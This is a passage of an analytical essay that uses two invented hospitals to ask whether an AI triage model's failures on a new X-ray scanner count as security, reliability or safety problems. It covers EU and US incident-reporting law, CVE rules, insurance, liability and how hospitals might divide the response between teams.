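Textbook definitions of security can be just as broad. O'Reilly's *What Is Security Engineering?* describes the field as building systems that remain dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". By that definition, all four X-ray stresses are part of a security engineer's work.

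Leveson and Young make a good case for analysing accidents and attacks together during system design. Their case is weaker after the analysis, because the causes need different repairs, such as adjusting the model for the new scanner and controlling who can write to the image store. Early accounts of STPA-Sec also relied on case studies, and the method had not yet been formally compared with red teams.

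Leveson's position is awkward for both sides of the argument about robustness. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020), she combines safety and security under one definition but insists that neither is the same as reliability. A system can be dangerous even when every part works as specified, like the ranking model whose specification overlooked small children. On this view, a hospital that assigns all non-adversarial robustness to "reliability and safety" is grouping safety with reliability when it is closer to security.

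Leveson also points out that people can define these words however they like, and recommends choosing the definition that most helps solve the problem. That standard is sensible, but it leaves open whether a broad definition helps.

### What happens when a word stretches

In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. The concept has since spread horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning an adult colleague, and vertically to milder ones, such as a single unkind act.

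In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the word "safety" has expanded beyond its traditional engineering meaning, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, they say, it has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to users' emotional wellbeing.

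Counting the new scanner as a security problem would broaden "security" to include problems that no attacker caused. Including the rounding error that adds a penny to a patient's bill would broaden the term further, to cover minor harms as well.

Fearnley and Habli describe the worries that a field that has to prevent almost every bad outcome has too much to do, and that its name becomes too vague to be useful. John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that a declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to making the US agency for workplace safety responsible for discrimination and layoffs too. Fearnley and Habli also say that researchers argue over what counts as safety and that some don't want the label at all.

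They also mention benefits. A wider concept encourages people to look for harms they would otherwise miss, and it makes developers state which harms they mean when they claim that a system is safe. They take no side on whether the expansion has been progress overall, but they think some boundaries may be worth keeping because they help people decide who is responsible for what and which tests to use.

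Ren and colleagues discuss the risk of "safetywashing", which means presenting general improvements in a model as progress on safety. The same could easily happen in security. If a change of scanner counted as a security incident, the ranking model's supplier could retrain the model on more scanners and report a large fall in security incidents, even though the image store was as open to intruders as before.

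This is only suggestive evidence that a broader meaning of "security" would do harm. Fearnley and Habli studied how people write about safety, and the problems they describe come mostly from critics' complaints. They didn't measure whether any system became more dangerous because a word's meaning had changed.

Their study also raises a difficulty with leaving robustness to safety teams. They quote Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who complain that attention to existential risk has perhaps overshadowed decades of engineering work on robust and reliable AI systems. At a company where "AI safety" mainly means preventing a future system from escaping human control, the safety team may have no more time for noisy sensors than the security team does. The hospital would do better to name its medical physicists as responsible for the new scanner than to assign it to "safety".

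## What the classification changes in practice

Two invented hospitals in the same EU country, St Anne's and Riverside, use the same ranking model and buy the same new scanner. On the scanner's fourth night at each hospital, the model gives a collapsed lung a middling score. Each patient waits six hours, gets worse, and stays in hospital an extra week. There was no attacker, but the staff don't know that yet. St Anne's logs a security incident, and Riverside logs a reliability fault.

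The classification largely determines which team is contacted first, what that team tests and how openly it discusses the failure. It has less effect on legal duties and money, because regulators, courts and insurers use their own definitions.

### The first day and the following weeks

The security engineer on duty at St Anne's gets the call at two in the morning. She saves copies of the X-ray and the logs, then looks up which accounts have written to the image store that week. She compares the stored X-ray with the copy still on the scanner, and they match. By noon she is fairly sure that nobody altered it. But she doesn't know why the score was low, and the model has been ranking the scanner's other images all morning.

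At Riverside, the call goes to the medical physicists, and nobody picks up until eight. The physicist who answers sorts the week's scores by scanner and sees that the new scanner's images consistently score lower. Before nine, he has asked the radiologists to read all images from that scanner promptly, whatever the model's score. He doesn't check the image store, so he would have missed it if someone had been altering X-rays.

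The times are invented, but the first moves differ because the two teams have different jobs. At two in the morning, both hospitals would have been right to have a radiologist read every image from the new scanner. That helps the next patient whether the cause is the contrast, a bad detector or an intruder, so nobody has to classify the problem before giving the instruction.

Over the following weeks, St Anne's brings in a red team, which discovers that eleven former employees' accounts can still change stored X-rays. Closing them makes the hospital safer from intruders but doesn't improve the model's scores. Riverside pools images with other hospitals and measures the AUROC separately for each scanner. The AUROC is 0.95 on the old scanner and 0.88 on the new one, below the required 0.92, so the supplier adjusts the model. St Anne's will have to run that test too, whatever it calls the problem,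 and Riverside may also have former employees' accounts that are still open.

### What the hospitals have to report

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), or NIS2, is a cybersecurity law that covers most medium-sized and large hospitals. It defines an incident, without mentioning an attacker, as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that run on computer systems.

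A hospital must report an incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that. Where applicable, the early warning must state whether the hospital suspects an unlawful or malicious act, which implies that incidents without an attacker also count.

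An overload that stops the model is clearly an incident under NIS2, because the service is no longer available. The new scanner is harder to classify, because the scores arrive on time, the images are authentic and no unauthorised person has seen them. It counts as an incident only if a service that gives wrong scores has lost its integrity. That is easier to argue under NIS2, which applies integrity to services as well as data, than under a definition limited to data. If it does count, the patient's extra week in hospital probably makes it serious enough to report.

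Banks and other financial companies follow a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). *How does DORA define “ICT-related incident”?* (2025), by the German financial regulator BaFin, describes an incident as an event, or a series of linked events, that the company did not plan, that compromises the security of its systems and that harms its data or services. DORA uses NIS2's definition of "security", which includes the ability to resist "any event" that may compromise data or services, so an accident can qualify as an incident.

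A bank's fraud model might start blocking thousands of genuine payments after a supplier changes the format of its data. This would probably count as an incident, because the bank didn't plan it and customers can't pay. If the bank shut the model down for scheduled maintenance, the same customers would be just as annoyed, but the shutdown wouldn't be an incident because it was planned. Companies have to report only major incidents, though they may also report significant cyber threats voluntarily. Bundesbank's *Digital operational resilience Act (DORA)* notes that similar duties already existed under earlier rules on payments and network security.

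American federal agencies, including the government's hospitals for veterans, use a definition that sounds closer to the intent test. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security, an occurrence is an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system. This doesn't require malice, because an employee who opens files without permission out of curiosity lacks lawful authority just as an intruder does. But "without lawful authority" would be an odd description of a failure caused by a worn-out detector.

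The American definition has a second part, which covers any violation of law, security policies, security procedures or rules on acceptable use. An agency can therefore make some accidents count as incidents through its own policies. If a veterans' hospital has a security policy that forbids connecting a new scanner before someone has tested the ranking model on it, connecting the scanner untested is an incident, even if the images turn out to be fine. Without that policy, the hospital might have no incident to report even if connecting the scanner led to a delay in a patient's care.

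### Harm instead of confidentiality, integrity and availability

The EU's AI Act bases its reporting requirement on the harm. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must report serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two if it involves critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

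The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents and malfunctions. It also counts indirect harm, such as when an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly and a doctor then makes a wrong decision that harms the patient. A longer stay in hospital counts as serious harm to health. The patients at St Anne's and Riverside seem to fit this description almost exactly.

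However, paragraph 10 of the article excludes most of these cases. If the AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Medical Device Regulation covers harm to health, and it defines an incident as, among other things, any malfunction or deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance. This definition doesn't require an attacker either. Inadequate information from the manufacturer also counts, so if the ranking model's manual didn't say which scanners the supplier had tested, that omission might itself be an incident.

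The biased model, which gives women with collapsed lungs lower scores than men, was the weakest candidate for a security problem under the four tests, but it may present the strongest case for a report under the AI Act. The draft guidance would have providers report infringements of fundamental rights only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, and one of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes people by gender. If the model were used across the country, its bias might be reportable even when the new scanner's errors were not.

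The duty has not yet taken effect. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the same postponed start dates for this duty as for the Act's other rules for high-risk systems. The bank still describes the Commission's guidance as a draft.

| Rule | What triggers it | Is an attacker required? | Does the new scanner count? |
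|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | An event that compromises data or services | No | Arguable: it depends on what integrity means |
| DORA | An unplanned event that compromises security and harms data or services | No | The law is for financial companies, but a bank's equivalent could count |
| US federal law | Danger to information or systems "without lawful authority", or a breach of law or policy | No, though the first part suits intruders best | Only clearly if it breaks a law or policy |
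| AI Act | Death, serious harm or an infringement of rights | No | Not for a medical device, unless it infringes fundamental rights |
| Medical Device Regulation | A malfunction or drop in a device's performance | No | Very probably |

None of these rules refers to the label in the hospital's own log. If the scanner case is an incident under NIS2, Riverside has to report it even though it wrote "reliability fault", and St Anne's can't create a duty to report by writing "security incident". The label still matters because it determines who reads the case. St Anne's security engineer probably knows the 24-hour deadline but may never have reported a faulty medical device, while Riverside's physicist may know how to contact the manufacturer but not know that a cybersecurity law could apply.

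Several reporting duties can apply at once. If the records clerk accidentally deletes forty patients' X-rays, the hospital may also have to report a breach of personal data, because EU data protection law counts accidental loss as a breach. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft guidance, explains that reporting duties under data protection law and the AI Act can apply at the same time. The Commission's draft reporting form has a field for other reporting duties. A hospital could add the same field to its own form and have someone who knows all the deadlines review every case.

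The AI Act also applies a practice from security investigations, the preservation of evidence. After reporting a serious incident, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect the later search for causes without first telling the authorities. The European Commission gives software updates, changed log files and overwritten training data as examples. A reliability engineer might well want to retrain the model immediately, but the provider would first have to inform the authorities, even if everyone agreed that the failure was an accident.

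### Whom the hospitals tell

St Anne's and Riverside differ most in what they say in public. St Anne's treats the model's weakness as confidential and tells only the supplier until it is repaired. Riverside warns every hospital it knows of with the same scanner on the first afternoon.

Security teams have a good reason for secrecy, because revealing a weakness can help attackers. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, explains that they weigh this risk against the benefit of disclosure. The risk is small if the weakness is already widely known among attackers. The case for keeping it secret until engineers have repaired the affected systems is stronger when very few people know about it.

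Keeping the new scanner's contrast problem secret is a mistake, because an intruder would gain very little from knowing about it and other hospitals are still using the model. Suppose 50 hospitals have this combination of scanner and model, and each X-rays two patients with collapsed lungs a week. If St Anne's and the supplier say nothing for four weeks, those hospitals will X-ray 400 such patients. If the model underrates one in ten, 40 will wait longer than they should.

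Publishing the details of an altered X-ray could easily do more harm than good. A description of a change that radiologists can't see but that reliably causes model errors would help an attacker, and the supplier might need months to fix the problem. A hospital that doesn't yet know the cause can tell other hospitals to have a radiologist read every image from this scanner, without describing the exact change that lowers the score.

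The OECD post warns that security professionals may obscure the facts that matter in cases about human rights or robotics if they ask for detailed documentation of an attack. At St Anne's, a form written for attacks might have six questions about how the intruder got in, which the engineer would leave blank, and no space for the scanner's make. The post suggests either leaving security incidents out of the common form or adding fields that people fill in only for those incidents, such as a classification of the vulnerability. Because investigators often can't tell at first whether an incident reveals a vulnerability, the post also calls for a clear way to reclassify a safety incident as a security incident.

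Qi and colleagues report that when the United States considered helping other countries with nuclear technology, it often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. A hospital that classifies every robustness problem as security could become just as reluctant to share information, even when sharing it would not put the hospital's systems at risk.

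### CVE numbers and bug bounties

If St Anne's wants the model's weakness publicly recorded as a vulnerability, it might ask for a CVE number. The CVE Program keeps a widely used list that gives each known software or hardware vulnerability a common reference number. VulDB, a vulnerability database, quotes the program's definition of a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that "can be exploited", causing a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability.

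This definition doesn't require anyone to have exploited the weakness yet, so Rowhammer would have fitted it before anyone had built a working attack. The new scanner case fits less well, because the hospital would have to explain what an attacker could gain from the model's trouble with contrast. The definition also covers conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy, but a genuine image from an approved scanner doesn't obviously violate one.

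Organisations called numbering authorities decide whether to assign CVE numbers, each for its own range of products. One of them, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, says the CVE Program deliberately avoids strict rules for many edge cases and leaves them to the authorities' judgement. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on August 25, 2026, have a section on determining what is a vulnerability and another on the authorities' judgement. Two authorities could therefore reasonably reach different decisions about the same model.

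As written, NIS2 defines a vulnerability more broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It takes "cyber threat" from the Cybersecurity Act, whose definition includes accidental events. Under a literal reading, the model's sensitivity to contrast could be a vulnerability that a new scanner "exploits", though most engineers would find that use of the word odd.

Riverside can still warn people without a CVE number. Medical device manufacturers send their customers safety notices, and a notice that names the scanner would probably reach the right radiologists sooner than an entry in the CVE list, which mainly security staff read. The choice of channel hardly matters to patients as long as someone sends a warning.

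Each company decides what its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, will cover. OpenAI's bounty, opened in April 2023, excluded problems with what its models said, including jailbreaks and invented facts, unless they also had a security impact on one of its services. The company considered such problems a poor fit for a bounty because engineers usually can't fix them one at a time, as they can ordinary bugs. Anthropic later offered rewards for jailbreaks in a separate programme. These examples are a few years old and the rules may have changed, but they suggest that even an attack on a model doesn't automatically count as a security bug. A radiographer who discovered the contrast problem by accident would have an even weaker claim to a reward.

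### Insurance and the CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting intruders, sent its customers a faulty update. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many wouldn't restart until someone repaired them by hand. Airlines, banks and hospitals lost service. The fault was in a security product, but no attack caused it.

Cyber insurance policies often separate security failures from system failures. A security failure is usually an intrusion, malicious software or a denial-of-service attack, while a system failure is usually an unplanned outage with an accidental cause. Some policies cover both, some cover only security failures, and some pay less for system failures. A company whose computers crashed because of CrowdStrike's update would normally have needed cover for system failure. It would also have had to check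 whether the policy included faults that began with a supplier, and how many hours of outage had to pass before cover began, known as the waiting period.

The difference can be large. Suppose a hospital loses €20,000 an hour for 30 hours, and its policy has a waiting period of ten hours. The insurable loss is

(30 − 10) × €20,000 = €400,000.

Suppose a hospital loses €400,000, and its insurance policy pays up to €1 million for security failures and up to €250,000 for system failures. The hospital gets the full €400,000 if an attack caused the loss, but only €250,000 if a faulty update did. If it bought no cover for system failures, it gets nothing after the update. A hospital should therefore read how a policy defines the two kinds of failure before buying it.

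The hospital can't improve its claim by writing "security incident" in its log, because the insurer will look at what happened and at the wording of the policy. A security team might call the CrowdStrike outage a security problem under the property test, because customers lost availability, but the insurer could still correctly refuse to treat it as a security failure.

Neither kind of cover would help St Anne's or Riverside much. The ranking model never stopped, so there was no outage to claim for. The hospitals face a claim from a patient whose treatment came too late, which normally falls under medical liability insurance. A hospital that relied on its cyber policy for all the risks of its AI systems could discover this gap only after a patient makes a claim.

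### Who is liable for the extra week

An attack can shift some blame away from a developer. Qi and colleagues write that in the United States, a developer that built no guardrails could be liable if its model failed and harmed someone. If the developer had followed best practice and users deliberately got past the guardrails, the attack might break the legal link between the developer and the harm. The developer could also point out that the industry has no settled practice for protecting language models from attack, which makes it harder to show that the developer was careless. Qi and colleagues stress that the law on AI liability is still unclear.

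This gives a developer a reason to describe a failure as an attack, much as Microsoft did with Tay. It also means the conceptual question can affect who pays, but only through the facts about what caused the failure. If an intruder altered the X-ray, the model's supplier can blame the intruder, and the patient's lawyer will ask why the hospital let anyone write to the image store. If the new scanner caused the delay, there is no intruder to blame, regardless of what St Anne's wrote in its log.

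In that case, the supplier would probably blame the hospital for connecting a scanner the model hadn't been trained on, and the hospital could reply that hospitals replace their scanners regularly and that the manual didn't warn against it. For reporting, the Commission's draft guidance similarly counts a failure only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A new scanner is very foreseeable, so the supplier would struggle to call this an unexpected use unless the manual had clearly ruled it out.

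A court would want to know what each hospital had tested before it switched the scanner on, when the staff first noticed the low scores, and what they did next. Riverside might have trouble explaining why nobody answered the phone for six hours, and St Anne's why the model kept ranking images until noon while the engineer looked for an intruder. Both problems come from how the hospitals handled the failure, whatever they called it. Under NIS2, at least, reporting an incident doesn't by itself increase a hospital's liability, so fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to delay the report.

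### Research grants

The category matters more for research money, because funders can write it into their terms. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on attacks. It covered robustness and reliability under uncertainty, and Qi and colleagues quote its call for proposals as also including resilience to rare but extreme risks, safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings, and reliability when people make mistakes. A study of the ranking model on new scanners would have fitted this list easily.

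The military programme for research on attacks was called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Both funders therefore used the word "robustness", and which of them a project suited depended on whether it involved an adversary.

To learn whether a defence against deliberately altered X-rays makes a model worse on images from a new scanner, researchers have to test the model on both, as Ford and colleagues did for image classifiers. A researcher whose grant covers only one kind of test might leave the other out, so funders that separate the two subjects should probably also pay for some comparisons.

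### Security as the owner

If the security team is responsible for all robustness problems, staff have one number to call, and at many hospitals someone will answer it at night. Someone also saves the logs before they are lost. The team also sees accidental failures that might reveal a weakness an attacker could use.

St Anne's experience shows the drawbacks of giving this work to a security team. The engineer began by looking for an intruder because that is her job, and she couldn't interpret the scores. Her team's habit of secrecy kept the news from other hospitals. The hospital could reduce these problems by giving the security team its own medical physicist and a rule for publishing accidents quickly. The physicist would then be doing a reliability engineer's job inside the security department, which may work well but gives little support to the idea that security engineers should do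 the work.

### Reliability or safety as the owner

*Adversa's Comments for the NIST AI RMF* proposed in 2021 that robustness should be grouped with reliability. Neelou and Polyakov, the founders of the AI security company Adversa.AI, wrote it in response to NIST's request for advice on its AI framework. They argued that because very different teams look after the parts of trustworthy AI, NIST should group those parts to match the structure of organisations, so that a company can see which team to ask.

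The proposed classification has three groups. "Reliable AI" describes how a system operates in normal conditions and includes robustness, accountability and transparency. "Resilient AI" describes how it operates in adversarial conditions and includes security, privacy and safety. "Responsible AI" describes how it complies with social norms and includes fairness, ethics and sustainability. Robustness here includes behaving predictably in uncertain situations and failing gracefully, so the new scanner belongs to the reliable group.

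Two people who sell AI security didn't claim this work for security. But their scheme classifies safety under adversarial conditions, so one team would handle the scanner's low scores and another would handle the harm those scores do to the patient. The biased model would go to a third team. NIST's 2023 framework also grouped robustness with reliability, but it gave safety its own heading.

Grouping by organisational structure also assumes that organisations have similar structures. A large technology company may have a team for each group, while a small hospital may have two technicians and a contractor. Neelou and Polyakov offer no survey or interviews to support their description of how companies divide the work. The survey of English health organisations counted clinical safety officers and missing safety documents, which gives some indication of capacity but doesn't show who looks after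 a model's robustness. The comparison of ownership arrangements must therefore rely mostly on reasoning about the work itself.

Riverside handled this failure better than St Anne's because the physicist knew what to compare and found the pattern within an hour. It would have done worse with an altered image. It also had nobody to call at night, but the hospital could fix that through staffing, without moving robustness to another team.

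### Split ownership with a rule for handing over

The third arrangement gives accidents to reliability or safety staff and attacks to security staff, but has both take part in the first response. Its weak point is the handover, where each team may think that the other has the case. A hospital could write a rule like this:

1. Whoever is on duty protects patients first, by having a radiologist read the affected images, and saves copies of the images, the logs and the current version of the model.
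2. A medical physicist compares the scores by scanner, and a security engineer compares the stored images with the scanner's own copies.
3. If the low scores follow the scanner and the copies match, the physicist takes the case. If any copy differs, or an unknown account has written to the store, the security engineer takes it.
4. If the cause is still unclear after a day, a named manager decides who leads, and both continue to work on it.
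5. The person who has the case keeps it until the other has accepted it in writing, and either can send it back if new evidence appears.

The second step would have taken St Anne's and Riverside perhaps an hour, since each had already done one half of it. The fifth step matters because the OECD post recommends only a route from safety to security. A hospital also needs a route back from security to safety, because many alarming events turn out to have causes such as a faulty cable.

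The rule works for most of the other hospital cases, with some changes. The physicist handles a worn detector, and the security engineer handles a deliberately altered image. During a surge in requests, an operations team can take the physicist's place and add capacity while the security engineer checks whether the requests are genuine. Whoever looks after the backups handles the clerk's deletion, and a security engineer should then ask why one account could erase so much. Neither the physicist nor the security engineer has an incident to respond to with the biased model, because nothing has changed. Someone has to look for the bias by comparing scores for men and women at regular intervals.

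If the ranking model and its equipment produce 200 faults a year and a joint response to each takes half an hour of a security engineer's time, the total is 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. If nearly all the faults are accidents, the hospital might reasonably limit the joint response to cases where a patient was harmed or the cause isn't obvious.

EU law doesn't require any of the three arrangements. The EU's NIS2 directive requires the organisations it covers to take an "all-hazards approach", with measures that include backups and disaster recovery as well as access control. Their managers must approve these measures and can be liable if the organisation fails to take them. The managers of St Anne's and Riverside therefore remain responsible for accidents that compromise their systems, whichever department does the work.

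The three arrangements look almost the same to a hospital technician working alone overnight. Under any of them, the technician needs a list of what to save, the authority to take the model out of use, and the phone numbers of a physicist and a security engineer who have agreed to take calls.
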